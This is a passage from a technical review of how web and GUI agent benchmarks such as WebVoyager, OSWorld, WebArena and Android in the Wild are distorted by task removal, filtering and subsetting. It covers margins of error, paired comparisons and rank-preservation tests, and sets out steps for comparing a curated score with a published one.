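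Steel's WebVoyager leaderboard, updated in March 2026, nevertheless ranks all these kinds of score together. Browser Use is sixth, Operator shares eighth place with an agent from the company Kura, and Skyvern is eleventh. Steel warns readers about edited task sets but doesn't mention any removals in its notes on Browser Use, Operator and Skyvern. It does note that Kura dropped 41 tasks, so Kura's score of 87.0% could be anywhere from 81.5% to 87.9% on the full set.

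The leaderboard also includes a score of 56.0% for Anthropic's computer-use agent, based on a sample of only 50 tasks that may not have been random. Even if it was, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent*, the announcement of the model behind Operator, lists 56.0% as the previous best result for agents that use a general screen, mouse and keyboard interface. This appears to be the same score, which would make OpenAI's 31-point improvement much less precise than it looks.

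### Whether the removed tasks were impossible

The developers gave sensible reasons for at least some of their removals. According to Zunic, Apple no longer showed prices for some of the products in the tasks, and other tasks relied on outdated information. Skyvern cites a task that asked when the Apple Vision Pro would be released, which stopped making sense once the headset was on sale.

The auditors accept that tasks can expire, but they considered many of the 55 tasks Browser Use removed difficult but possible. If they are right, removing those tasks can change a ranking, because a better agent might have passed them. The auditors don't say how many of the 55 they consider possible, so their finding can't narrow the bounds. Browser Use published the list, so someone could settle much of the disagreement by attempting each task by hand, though the websites have changed since.

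Zunic cites the lack of suitable chocolate chip cookie recipes as one reason some tasks were impossible. Skyvern kept a task about finding a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe but changed it to ask for at least 4.5 stars. The auditors describe the five-star version as significantly harder and say it often requires an agent to look through several pages of results. If Zunic meant the same task, one company removed it, another made it easier, and the auditors considered it usable as written.

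Skyvern's range of 84.8% to 86.0% is narrow because it removed only eight tasks. However, the auditors found that it had also reworded numerous other tasks in ways that made them easier. The bounds treat those tasks as unchanged, so Skyvern's score on the original wording could be below 84.8%. The summary in Skyvern's announcement mentions only the eight removals and some updated dates, although the announcement links to a full list of changes.

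Dates cause a similar problem for most groups. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, and developers have moved these dates forward by different amounts. Browser Use added a year, *Back to Basics* added three, and an earlier test of another agent added eight months. An agent may have to click through a booking calendar month by month, so a later date can make a task longer without changing the number of tasks.

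Browser Use's score also benefits from how the company corrected its AI judge, because people reviewed the results the judge had marked "failed" or "unknown" but not those it had marked as successes. Worst-case bounds don't account for this either, so the lower bound of 81.5% could be too high if the judge marked many failures as successes.

The auditors also have an interest in the result. Most of them work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent called Agent-E, and several helped develop it. The audit lists Agent-E at 73.2% and a later version at 81.2%, both on all 643 tasks with CAPTCHAs counted as failures. A reader who discounts scores from smaller task sets will think better of Agent-E. This is no reason to doubt the removal counts, because the companies confirm them. But the claim that many tasks were merely difficult rests on the auditors' judgement and is worth checking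 independently.

### Operator's score on the revised benchmark

Besides auditing WebVoyager, *Emergence WebVoyager* introduced a revised version with 535 tasks. OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% on it, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original. Even if the tasks OpenAI removed were hard, removing them could have raised its score by only a small part of the 18-point difference.

OpenAI removed 35 tasks. Even if Operator had failed all of them, it would have scored 82.3% on the full set, so the removals added at most 4.7 points. The remaining difference of nearly 14 points must have some other cause.

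Emergence AI's own removals probably account for a little more. It judged that about 15% of the original tasks were too easy, often because a language model could answer them without visiting a website. One asked for the men's 100-metre world record. If Operator passed all of the easy tasks, removing them would lower its score from 87% to about 85%. The harder tasks that replaced them could have had a larger effect.

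The rules also changed. In the original benchmark, an agent that got stuck on a recipe website could look for the recipe on another one. The revised instructions name the website, and an agent fails if it completes the task on a different one. But the new rules let people help the agent past CAPTCHAs and repeat attempts that failed because of an outage, which should raise scores.

People judged the new results, whereas OpenAI had used GPT-4o, and the choice of judge can make a big difference. Awadallah and colleagues found that their agent, Fara-7B, scored 73.5% on their edited version of WebVoyager with GPT-4o as the judge, but about 62% when the company Browserbase had people judge its runs on the same tasks.

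Human judging isn't the whole explanation, though. Awadallah and colleagues also tested OpenAI's computer-use model in late 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge, and it averaged 70.9% over three runs. They had removed about 48 tasks, more than OpenAI did, and updated the dates in another 50. Even if the model had passed all 48 removed tasks, it would have scored only about 73% on the full set, well below 82.3%, the lowest possible reading of OpenAI's result.

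Their test allowed 100 steps per task instead of OpenAI's 200, used a different browser, and ran months later, after the websites had changed. The model that OpenAI offered to developers may also have differed from the one it tested. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most. To find out how much the revised tasks themselves lower the score, someone would need to run the same version of Operator on the old and new tasks in the same week, with the same people judging both.

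### Choosing tasks by agents' results

Some benchmark developers keep or drop tasks based on whether models can solve them. This takes much less work than inspecting every task, but it biases the benchmark because the selection depends on those models' abilities. The direction of the bias depends on whether the developers drop the tasks the models fail or the ones they pass.

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with unclear or mistaken instructions. They took database, operating-system and software-service tasks from older benchmarks and ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on the original instructions. They kept only the tasks that at least two of the three models completed.

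This filter raises scores. The three models averaged 32% on the operating-system tasks before filtering. At least two of the three models passed each remaining task, so their average on those tasks in the same runs must be at least 67%. The filter removes broken tasks, but it also removes working tasks that are too hard for two of the three models. A newer model that could solve those tasks gets no credit for doing so.

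The filter also makes strong models harder to tell apart. On the remaining database and operating-system tasks with clear instructions, six of the seven models that Bao and colleagues tested scored between 84.8% and 91.8%. They don't report the models' scores on the discarded tasks, so readers can't calculate how much the filter raised each score.

The choice is reasonable for comparing each model's results on clear and faulty versions of the same tasks, because a model that fails the clear version can't do worse on the faulty one. But the size of the drop applies only to tasks that fairly capable models can usually do. The scores don't measure how often an agent completes database tasks in general.

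Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, filtered in the opposite direction, to avoid tasks that were too easy. They assembled 233 tasks from 22 benchmarks, including some for controlling a desktop. They ran the model Qwen3.5-27B three times on each single-step task and dropped any task it solved every time.

Dropping easy tasks lowers scores, and probably lowers Qwen3.5-27B's score most. That model loses tasks it could do reliably, while a model with different strengths keeps some tasks that are easy for it but not for Qwen. This matters because Qwen3.5-27B is also one of the 42 models that Liu and colleagues compare. The effect on the overall ranking is probably modest, since only 40 of the 233 tasks are single-step.

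In both cases, it is important to score the agents on new runs. Agents pass some tasks by luck, and a filter that keeps the tasks they passed also keeps those lucky passes. Suppose three equally good agents have a 50% chance of passing each task in a benchmark, and researchers keep the tasks that at least two of them pass. The agents will average 75% on the kept tasks in those same runs. On new runs, they will average 50%, because the kept tasks are no easier than the rest.

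Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the tasks that two out of three agents pass are easier on average, so part of the increase would remain in a new run. A new run removes the part that comes from luck, but the score still isn't an estimate of the full-set score.

A filter that drops solved tasks has the reverse problem. If the researchers in this example dropped the tasks that all three agents passed, the agents would average 43% on the same runs and 50% on new ones. Something similar may have happened to Qwen3.5-27B. It failed each surviving single-step task at least once during the filtering runs, so it can't have averaged more than 67% on them. In the published evaluation, it scored 85.8% on the 20 of those tasks that used only text. Luck could explain some of that rise, and so could the web search and other tools in the published evaluation, if the filtering runs didn't include them.

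Bao and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by filtering with three models and reporting scores for seven others. *Back to Basics* has a milder version, because one of the two runs used to identify blocked websites also supplied the 60.3% and 69.2% scores. Removing whole websites limits the role of luck on a site like Cambridge Dictionary, where 93% of 86 attempts ended at a bot check. It helps less with phys.org, which had a single Online-Mind2Web task and was dropped because one of two attempts was blocked. The paper's main comparisons use separate runs on the fixed lists of tasks.

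## Checking that a smaller test set still distinguishes agents

Removing tasks makes scores less precise, even when the removal favors no agent. With fewer tasks, chance has more influence on which agent scores higher, so researchers who shorten a benchmark should check how small a difference between agents the remaining tasks can detect.

### The margin of error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks its developers could have written. If an agent has a success rate of *p* on *n* tasks, the approximate 95% margin of error is

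$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest for an agent that scores 50%:

| Number of tasks | Where this number occurs | Margin at 50% |
|---:|---|---:|
| 39 | A medium-difficulty subset of Terminal-Bench 2.0 | ±16 points |
| 96 | Bai and colleagues' Android in the Wild tasks | ±10 points |
| 150 | Dong and colleagues' audit of recorded failures | ±8 points |
| 300 | The OSWorld tasks in *ENVS* | ±6 points |
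| 361 | OSWorld without the Google Drive tasks | ±5 points |
| 812 | WebArena | ±3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Near-duplicate tasks make the true margin wider than the one in the table, because they lower the effective number of tasks.

These margins apply to an agent's score on similar tasks in general. The margin for its score on the full benchmark is a little smaller, because that score includes the tasks already run. If researchers run a random 150 of OSWorld's 361 tasks, the margin for the score on all 361 is about ±6 points instead of ±8.

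The formula fails for small test sets when the score is close to 0% or 100%. An agent that passes 37 of 39 tasks gets a range of 87.9% to 101.8%, and one that passes all 39 gets a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The Wilson interval is 83.1% to 98.6% for the first agent and 91.0% to 100% for the second. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simple formula, which is based on the central limit theorem, for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that the Wilson interval performs well. For an agent that scores 50% on 300 tasks, the endpoints of the two intervals differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

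### Comparing two agents task by task

When researchers compare two agents' percentage scores, they have to account for the uncertainty in both. If both agents ran the same tasks, comparing their results task by task is usually more precise. Only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help show which agent is better.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | B passed | B failed |
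|---|---:|---:|
| A passed | 56 | 12 |
| A failed | 2 | 30 |

Agent A scores 68% and agent B scores 58%. As two separate percentages, they differ by 10 points with a margin of ±13.3, so the lead could easily be luck. The paired margin uses the 12 tasks that only A passed (*b*) and the two that only B passed (*c*):

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1.96}{100}\sqrt{14-1}\approx 7.1\text{ points}$$

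The difference is now 10 points ± 7.1, so the interval excludes zero. If the agents were equally good, the 14 tasks would be like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

Pairing helps because the two agents mostly pass and fail the same tasks. If A had passed 28 tasks that B failed, and B had passed 18 that A failed, their scores could still be 68% and 58%, but the paired margin would be ±13.1 points, barely smaller than the unpaired margin.

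Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired margin for a difference is usually about the same as the margin for a single score. The table of margins therefore also gives a rough estimate of the smallest difference a test set can detect. With 361 tasks and scores near 50%, that is about 5 points, compared with about 7 if the two scores are treated as independent. Wang's data came from language-model tests and coding agents, so researchers testing GUI agents should calculate their own paired margin if they have the results for each task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

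Running each task several times and averaging the results also helps. Wang distinguishes between noise from an agent's varying results on the same task and noise from the choice of tasks. Averaging over runs reduces only the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between typical models was 11 points when comparing their separate percentages, 8 when pairing their results by problem, and 2 to 4 when also averaging over runs.

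Running a 50-task test set five times still tests an agent on only 50 tasks. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, notes that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one researchers get by treating repeated attempts at a task as independent.

A GUI agent's score can also look more precise than it is because repeated runs give nearly the same results. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. Its score had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points across runs, and 48 of the tasks received the same score every time. The agent fully completed 87.2% of the tasks on average, so the margin of error for a random set of 50 similar tasks would be about ±9 points. More runs would barely reduce that margin.

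### Preserving the score or the ranking

A smaller test set can keep agents in the same order while changing all their scores. If three agents score 40%, 55% and 70% on the full set but 52%, 65% and 78% on the subset, their ranking is unchanged but their scores are 8 to 12 points higher. A subset can also come within two points of every agent's full-set score and still reverse the order of two agents that are one point apart.

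These two aims need different tests. Researchers can check whether a subset preserves scores by calculating the average error in percentage points, or *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score.

Researchers can compare the agent rankings from the full and smaller test sets using Spearman's *ρ*, which compares each agent's position in the two rankings, or Kendall's *τ*, which compares the order of each pair of agents. Both equal 1 when the rankings match. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (*τ* + 1)/2, so a *τ* of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

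A high correlation can hide an important mistake. With nine agents, swapping first and second place still gives a *ρ* of 0.983. A high correlation is also easy to get when the agents differ widely in ability, since almost any 50 tasks can separate an agent that scores 20% from one that scores 80%. Anyone using a subset to pick the best agent should therefore check the closest pairs near the top separately.

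### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

The broadest test of these methods is in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which used public results from eight benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had the most agents, 101, and contained 89 tasks. The other seven benchmarks had 13 to 38 agents each and covered coding, science, customer service, general assistance and web browsing. Only Online-Mind2Web was devoted to web browsing.

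Ndzomga's preferred method keeps tasks that had pass rates between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts. Tasks with pass rates near 50% give the most information, while those that all agents pass or all agents fail can't distinguish between them. He compared this method with five other ways of choosing the same number of tasks: picking them at random, sampling evenly across difficulty levels, taking the easiest, taking the hardest, and using a "greedy" method that repeatedly adds the task that most improves the prediction of scores on the full benchmark.

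He tested each subset on agents whose results he had not used to choose it. Some tests used agents that joined a leaderboard later, and others used agents with a new scaffold, the software that controls a model's tools, memory and retries. The table shows the result for the best selection method on each benchmark, with the average of all the methods in parentheses.

| Agents used for testing | Spearman's *ρ* | Kendall's *τ* | *R*² for scores |
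|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 (0.91) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.90 (0.74) |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 (0.86) | 0.84 (0.79) | 0.54 (0.46) |
| Agents that joined later | 0.90 (0.85) | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.71 (0.52) |
| Agents with a new scaffold | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.80 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.50) |

The rankings held up much better than the scores. The first numbers are somewhat better than can be expected in practice, because nobody knows in advance which method will work best on a benchmark. Even with a *τ* of 0.80, a ranking of 20 agents would have 19 of its 190 pairs in the wrong order.

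Ndzomga suggests a simple reason for the difference. A subset and a new scaffold both change the relationship between subset scores and full scores, roughly as follows:

$$\text{full score}\approx a\times\text{subset score}+b+\text{error}$$

If *a* is positive and the same for every agent, changing *a* or *b* makes the predicted scores wrong but does not change the agents' order. Only the error term can reverse the order of two agents, and only if it is larger than the gap between them. A subset can therefore rank the full set of agents well and still be unreliable for two agents with nearly equal scores.

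Across all the tests, medium-difficulty tasks had the highest average *ρ* (0.91) and the hardest tasks had the lowest (0.64). The easiest tasks had a surprisingly high average (0.89), but on several benchmarks most tasks were hard, so the "easiest" tasks were largely the medium ones.

On Online-Mind2Web, the medium-difficulty rule cut the number of tasks from 300 to 95 and kept *ρ* between 0.91 and 0.94. Random subsets averaged only 0.81 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. An agent's success on one task was almost unrelated to its success on others, so the choice of tasks mattered a lot. With new scaffolds, *R*² on this benchmark fell below zero even though *ρ* stayed above 0.90. The ranking was still useful, but the predicted scores were less accurate than predicting the average score for every agent.

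Ndzomga therefore recommends publishing rankings from a reduced set rather than raw scores. The method requires full-set results from at least five to ten agents, and enough tasks of medium difficulty. The science benchmark SciCode had only four such tasks, too few for a dependable ranking.

### Matching the full set's pattern of results

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted a subset of OSWorld that preserved both agents' scores and their rankings. They removed tasks that require live internet services, which left 295 of 369, and ran nine agents on all 295. They described each task by the agents' partial scores and by which agents completed it fully, so two tasks are close together if the agents performed similarly on both.

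They then looked for the subset whose results were distributed most like those of the full set. Apart from a scaling factor, they minimised the "energy distance":

$$E=2\,\bar d(\text{subset, full set})-\bar d(\text{within subset})-\bar d(\text{within full set})$$

Here *d̄* is the average distance between tasks. The first term favours tasks that resemble the rest of the benchmark, and the second favours variety, which prevents the method from choosing 50 nearly identical tasks. Their program started from 100 different subsets, swapped one task at a time in each until no swap reduced *E*, and kept the best result.

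The researchers tested the method by leaving out one agent, choosing tasks using the other agents' results, and comparing the omitted agent's score on the subset with its score on the full set. They repeated this for every agent. They then chose the smallest subset for which the rank correlations for both partial scores and full completions were at least 0.95 and remained so when the subset had one task more or fewer.

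| Benchmark | Tasks in subset | *ρ*, partial scores | *ρ*, full completions | Average error, partial scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 49 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 4.4 points |
| OSWorld | 50 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 2.2 points |
| OSWorld | 51 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 4.2 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 51 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 1.7 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 52 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 1.3 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 53 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.7 points |

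The smaller OSWorld test set largely preserves the ranking of the nine agents, since a *ρ* of 0.983 means that only two neighbours changed places. The score error is less convincing. It was 2.2 points with 50 tasks but about 4 with 49 or 51, so the low figure at 50 seems to be partly luck.

Random subsets of 50 tasks balanced by difficulty had an average error of 4.0 points, so the more elaborate method may have only a small advantage. With 32 tasks, the more elaborate method had an average error of 4.4 points, compared with 5.1 for balanced random subsets and 6.0 for ordinary random ones.

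The OSWorld 2.0 result is even weaker evidence for the method. Aggarwal and colleagues started with 63 of the benchmark's 108 tasks and kept 52, so the subset score and the full score were based on mostly the same results. The score on a random 52 of the 63 would typically differ from the full score by only about two points.

The final subsets were chosen using all the agents, so none were left to test those subsets on. The leave-one-out figures apply to the selection method, not to the final subsets. Another group could test the subsets by running a few new agents on the full sets.

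Some benchmarks contain so much overlap that very few tasks seem enough to rank agents. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested 16 combinations of models and scaffolds on 54 benchmarks, most of them outside GUI control. Within a typical benchmark, three tasks could nearly reproduce the full ranking, with an average *ρ* of 0.92. *ρ* was 0.99 for the search benchmark WideSearch but 0.75 for the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, whose tasks are more varied.

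However, those three tasks were chosen after the results were known. With 100 tasks to choose from and only 16 systems to rank, some tasks will match the ranking by chance and may rank the next system less accurately. The figures show how much overlap there was for those 16 systems, but they are not evidence that three tasks can replace a benchmark.

All 16 systems scored the same on another 731 of the 6,627 tasks, so removing those tasks wouldn't have changed the ranking. A single common factor explained 67% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32% of the variation in results on individual tasks, so a subset that ranks agents correctly overall could still fail to show that one of them is bad at spreadsheets.

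### Why new agents can outgrow a subset

A subset chosen from past results is suited to the agents that produced those results. If new agents pass nearly all the medium-difficulty tasks, the remaining differences between them will be on the harder tasks that the researchers dropped.

The 50-task version of OSWorld may fail to separate some agents. GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 91.6%, including partial credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash got the same score at its low and medium settings, as did Astra in four of its five runs at its low setting. Neither model was among the nine that Aggarwal and colleagues used to choose the tasks. On their OSWorld 2.0 subset, Astra at its highest setting scored 76.9% and Gemini at its low setting 35.3%, so the longer tasks show a large difference between agents that scored the same on the 50 shorter ones. The full OSWorld set might also fail to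 separate these agents, since its top scores are close together too, but 295 tasks would give them more chances to differ.

Ndzomga's tests on later agents are encouraging, but on Terminal-Bench they covered only three and a half months. He warns that a large jump in ability could invalidate a subset, and suggests running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if *ρ* falls below 0.75. That threshold seems too low for identifying the best agent, because in a ranking of ten agents, the true leader could fall to sixth and *ρ* would still be 0.82.

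A safer rule would be to run the full set whenever the leading agents pass about 90% of the subset, or when the gap between them is smaller than the paired margin. Researchers could also keep a few tasks that no current agent passes, as long as someone has shown that the tasks can be completed. These tasks don't affect the current ranking, but they would allow better agents to score higher.

### Subsets left over after removal

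When researchers remove tasks that can't be executed, the remaining tasks may not represent the full benchmark. The 300 OSWorld tasks in *ENVS* have the same ±6-point margin as a random 300, but that margin accounts only for sampling error, not for the shortage of Chrome and multi-application tasks. Adding more tasks of the remaining kinds would shrink the margin without correcting that shortage.

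*Web$hell* (2026), a paper on an interface for web agents, counted only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers couldn't download. The effect on the score is small, since an agent that passed all 23 would score only 2.8 points higher on the full set than if it failed them all. But nobody chose the 789 tasks for balance, and the missing ones all depend on the same website.

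*CUA-SPEEDRUN* combines both kinds of subset. Three reviewers first excluded any OSWorld task that at least one of them thought required a live service, which left 295 tasks. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* then selects 50 tasks to represent those 295. The published correlations compare the 50 with the 295, so they can't show whether removing the other 74 changed the ranking.

Researchers can test a leftover subset in much the same way as a designed one. They need task-by-task results from agents that other groups have run on the full set. They can then recalculate those agents' scores on the leftover tasks and compare the scores and ranking with those from the full set. A close match would be reassuring, although their own agent might still be unusually strong or weak on the missing tasks.

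### WebArena Verified Hard

Some subsets aren't meant to represent the full benchmark. WebArena Verified Hard, for example, favours difficult tasks so that a cheaper test still challenges strong agents. According to *Hard Subset*, a page in the benchmark's documentation, the ServiceNow team estimated each task's difficulty from eight agents' runs, taking into account how many steps the agents had used. The team then kept up to three of the hardest tasks in each category on each website, or up to two if agents usually succeeded in that category.

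The limits per category stop one type of difficult task from dominating. The team also used criteria other than difficulty, excluding tasks that use only the map website because of contamination problems and keeping all 48 tasks that involve several websites. Only 48.1% of the resulting 258 tasks meet the team's threshold for "hard", a predicted success rate of 20% or less.

That mixture is probably good for ranking agents, since Ndzomga's hardest-only subsets performed so badly. Selecting hard tasks also tends to select broken ones. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest candidates from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. The WebArena Verified team's earlier audit should reduce this problem.

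Most agents should score lower on the hard subset than on the full set, especially the eight whose runs determined the difficulty estimates, so a score on the subset is not an estimate of the full score.

The subset grew from 137 tasks in the workshop abstract for *WebArena Verified* to 258 in release 1.2.3 of the *WebArena Verified* software. This reduced the share of the full set left out from 83% to 68%, and the margin of error for an agent that scores 50% from about ±8 points to about ±6.

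The two versions can also differ in difficulty. A paper that reports "45% on WebArena Verified Hard" should therefore give the release and the number of tasks. The software package includes a file listing the IDs of the 258 tasks, so another group can run the same set.

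## Comparing a curated score with a published one

Groups that run a published subset such as WebArena Verified Hard can compare scores on the same tasks. Comparison is usually harder for researchers who curate a benchmark themselves, because they want to know whether their agent beats an older one that another group scored on a different set. What they can conclude depends on how much both groups published.

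### The steps in order

1. Compare the task identifiers and the benchmark version. Two sets of equal size can contain different tasks.
2. Compare the checkers, the step limits, the starting states and the dates of the runs. Any of these can change a score even when the tasks match.
3. If both groups published a result for every task, recalculate both scores on the tasks they share.
4. If they didn't, run the older agent on the curated set, under the same conditions as the new agent.
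5. If nobody can run the older agent, calculate worst-case bounds for the new agent on the older set and see whether the published score falls outside them.
6. If the bounds are too wide, or there is too little information to calculate them, state that no comparison is possible.

Recalculating both scores on shared tasks comes before a re-run because it takes almost no work. Suppose a new agent passes 56 of the 80 tasks in a curated set (70%), and an older agent passed 60 of the 100 in the original set (60%). The two sets share 75 tasks, of which the new agent passed 51 (68%) and the older one 48 (64%), so the lead shrinks from ten points to four. If the group testing the new agent merged near-duplicates, only the exact variants that both agents attempted count as shared.

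This doesn't remove differences in dates or checkers. If both groups saved screenshots, one judge can grade all the recordings, but only new runs can account for changes to a website between the two evaluations.

A re-run tests both agents on the same websites, in the same week and with the same checker, but the new agent's developers usually run it. They may have tuned their own agent for months and set up the older one in an afternoon, which would make the older agent look worse than it is. A sensible safeguard is to re-run the older agent on its original test set as well and report how close it comes to its published score.

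Worst-case bounds work only if the curated tasks are an unaltered part of the older set.

### The test sets called Android in the Wild

These steps are hard to apply to Android in the Wild, because it has no sandbox or checker of its own. Its standard metric is the action-matching score, which measures how often an agent predicts the next action in a human demonstration, so a percentage published for it may not be a success rate. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* compared this metric with human judgements of success for three agents and the human demonstrators. Action matching put one of the six possible pairs in the wrong order. It scored the large version of an agent called AutoUI above the base version, although the large version completed almost no tasks.

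The same paper lists all 120 of its test tasks, which makes the first step easy. Of the 40 shopping tasks, 35 involve a shopping cart, for example adding Bose headphones to the cart at Costco. Bai and colleagues excluded cart operations from their DigiRL test set and kept only five shops. Of the five tasks without a cart, three use Goodreads or AliExpress, which aren't among those shops. At most two of the 40 tasks could therefore appear in the DigiRL set, even though both sets come from the shopping part of Android in the Wild.

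The paper also reports a separate experiment in which the base version of AutoUI passed 15 of 96 general tasks. In the DigiRL tests, AutoUI passed 14 of 96 general tasks. The tasks may not be the same, because the paper describes sampling its 96, while DigiRL describes taking the first 96 in the file.

Three later papers adopted test sets of the same size as DigiRL's. All of them study reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error:

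- *Digi-Q* (2025) trains a phone agent on recorded attempts, without new interaction.
- Feng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning*, introduce CoSo, which concentrates an agent's exploration on the words that determine its next action.
- Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hi-Agent*, use one model to plan the next step and another to carry it out.

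Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, made larger sets for an agent that learns from tasks generated by exploring apps.

| Source | General tasks | Shopping tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, main test | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, training experiment | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Bai and colleagues | 96 | 96 | 0 |
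| *Digi-Q* | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Feng and colleagues | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 300 | 150 | 0 |

The four papers with 96 general and 96 shopping tasks probably share most or all of them, since each refers to the first 96 instructions or follows the DigiRL setup. However, Feng and colleagues illustrate their shopping tasks with a search on eBay, which isn't one of DigiRL's five shops. The example may describe the original dataset, but a list of task identifiers would have shown whether the tasks are the same.

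Their step limits do match DigiRL's, at 10 for general tasks and 20 for shopping tasks. Bai and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and compared its judgments with human ones. For almost every agent, the two success rates differed by less than 3 percentage points, so replacing this judge with a person should not change a score much, but replacing it with a weaker model could. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Qwen-VL-chat agreed with people on only 70.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for GPT-4V.

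The starting state can matter more than any of this. Wu and colleagues started the general tasks from the phone's list of all apps instead of its home screen, which moved the app icons. DigiRL's success rate fell from 71.9% to 27.6%, while Hi-Agent's fell only from 87.9% to 83.2%. DigiRL seems to have learned where icons usually are. Re-running it on an emulator with a different home screen could give a very low score even if the tasks are the same.

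### Published and re-run scores for DigiRL

DigiRL is a training method, so groups that re-run it usually train a new agent. Two later papers report doing this and testing their agents on sets of 96 tasks.

| Source of the DigiRL score | General | Shopping |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bai and colleagues, original result | 71.9% | 67.2% |
| *Digi-Q*, re-run | 74.5% | 57.3% |
| Feng and colleagues, re-run | 62.7% | 64.2% |

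The general scores span almost 12 points and the shopping scores almost 10. A new agent could look better or worse than DigiRL depending on which row its developers copied.

CoSo scored 71.3% on the general tasks, slightly below DigiRL's published 71.9%, so a reader comparing the two papers would see no progress. But when Feng and colleagues ran DigiRL's official code, they got 62.7%, which puts CoSo 8.6 points ahead. On the shopping tasks, CoSo's 70.5% is 3.3 points above DigiRL's published score and 6.3 above the re-run.

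The re-run is the better comparison because both agents used the same code base and nearly all the same settings. It still isn't conclusive, because the 8.6-point lead has a margin of error of roughly ±9.5 points. Each score is an average of three training runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points. CoSo also led on both sets of training tasks, which makes a real improvement more likely, but three runs are too few to measure the size of any improvement.

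It is also unclear why the re-run general score was nine points below the original. Changed websites, a different emulator and an unlucky set of training runs are all possible causes. Feng and colleagues copied the scores of several other agents, including GPT-4V and CogAgent, from the 2024 paper. If the test had become harder by the time they ran CoSo, those copied scores are too high for a fair comparison.

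*Digi-Q* argues for using old scores anyway. By early 2025, some shopping websites had started blocking agents, so the researchers expected any agent to score lower on the shopping tasks than it would have in March 2024. If a new agent beats an old score despite the blocking, it should also beat the older agent today.

This reasoning is sound if every change made the test harder. But when the same researchers re-tested AutoUI, its score rose from 17.7% to 25.0% on the shopping set and from 14.6% to 22.9% on the general set. With 96 tasks in each set, that is seven more shopping tasks and eight more general tasks. Some of the rise may be luck, but something other than the blocking probably changed too. A small lead over an old score is therefore weak evidence that the new agent is better, even if the blocked websites lower the new agent's score.

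### Hi-Agent's two shopping scores

Wu and colleagues report 87.9% for Hi-Agent on the general tasks and 68.8% on the shopping tasks. Their table gives DigiRL 71.9% and 67.2%. These figures match the 2024 paper, including the standard deviations, so Wu and colleagues almost certainly copied them. The rows for AutoUI and another training method match *Digi-Q* instead. The table therefore compares Hi-Agent with scores from at least two earlier periods.

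For the general tasks, the choice of DigiRL score makes little difference. Hi-Agent leads the published score by 16 points and the best re-run by more than 13. Six of the 96 test instructions also appear among Hi-Agent's training instructions, but that is too few to explain the lead. The shopping result is much less certain. Hi-Agent is 1.6 points ahead of the published score, or one to two tasks, but 11.5 points ahead of the re-run in *Digi-Q*.

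In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report a second shopping score of 91.2%. Tasks on two of the five shops had consistently failed because Newegg blocked the agent and Costco's website didn't accept the Enter key. They replaced both shops with eBay and ran the shopping tasks again, which raised the score by 22.4 points. This change replaced tasks, much like OSWorld's move from SeatGeek to Ticketek, although Wu and colleagues call it a correction of environment errors.

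The number of changed tasks isn't reported, but it can be estimated from the scores. Hi-Agent originally passed 66 of the 96 tasks. If it failed every task on the two blocked shops, Newegg and Costco, then all 66 passes came from the other three shops, and at most 30 tasks used the blocked ones. The new score is about 22 passes higher, so if the results on the other shops stayed the same, at least 22 tasks moved to eBay. The replacement therefore probably affected between 22 and 30 tasks, roughly a quarter of the set.

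The appendix reports no new score for DigiRL or any other agent on the eBay version. DigiRL would probably have gained from the replacement too, so the gap between Hi-Agent's 91.2% and DigiRL's 67.2% is not good evidence of a 24-point lead.

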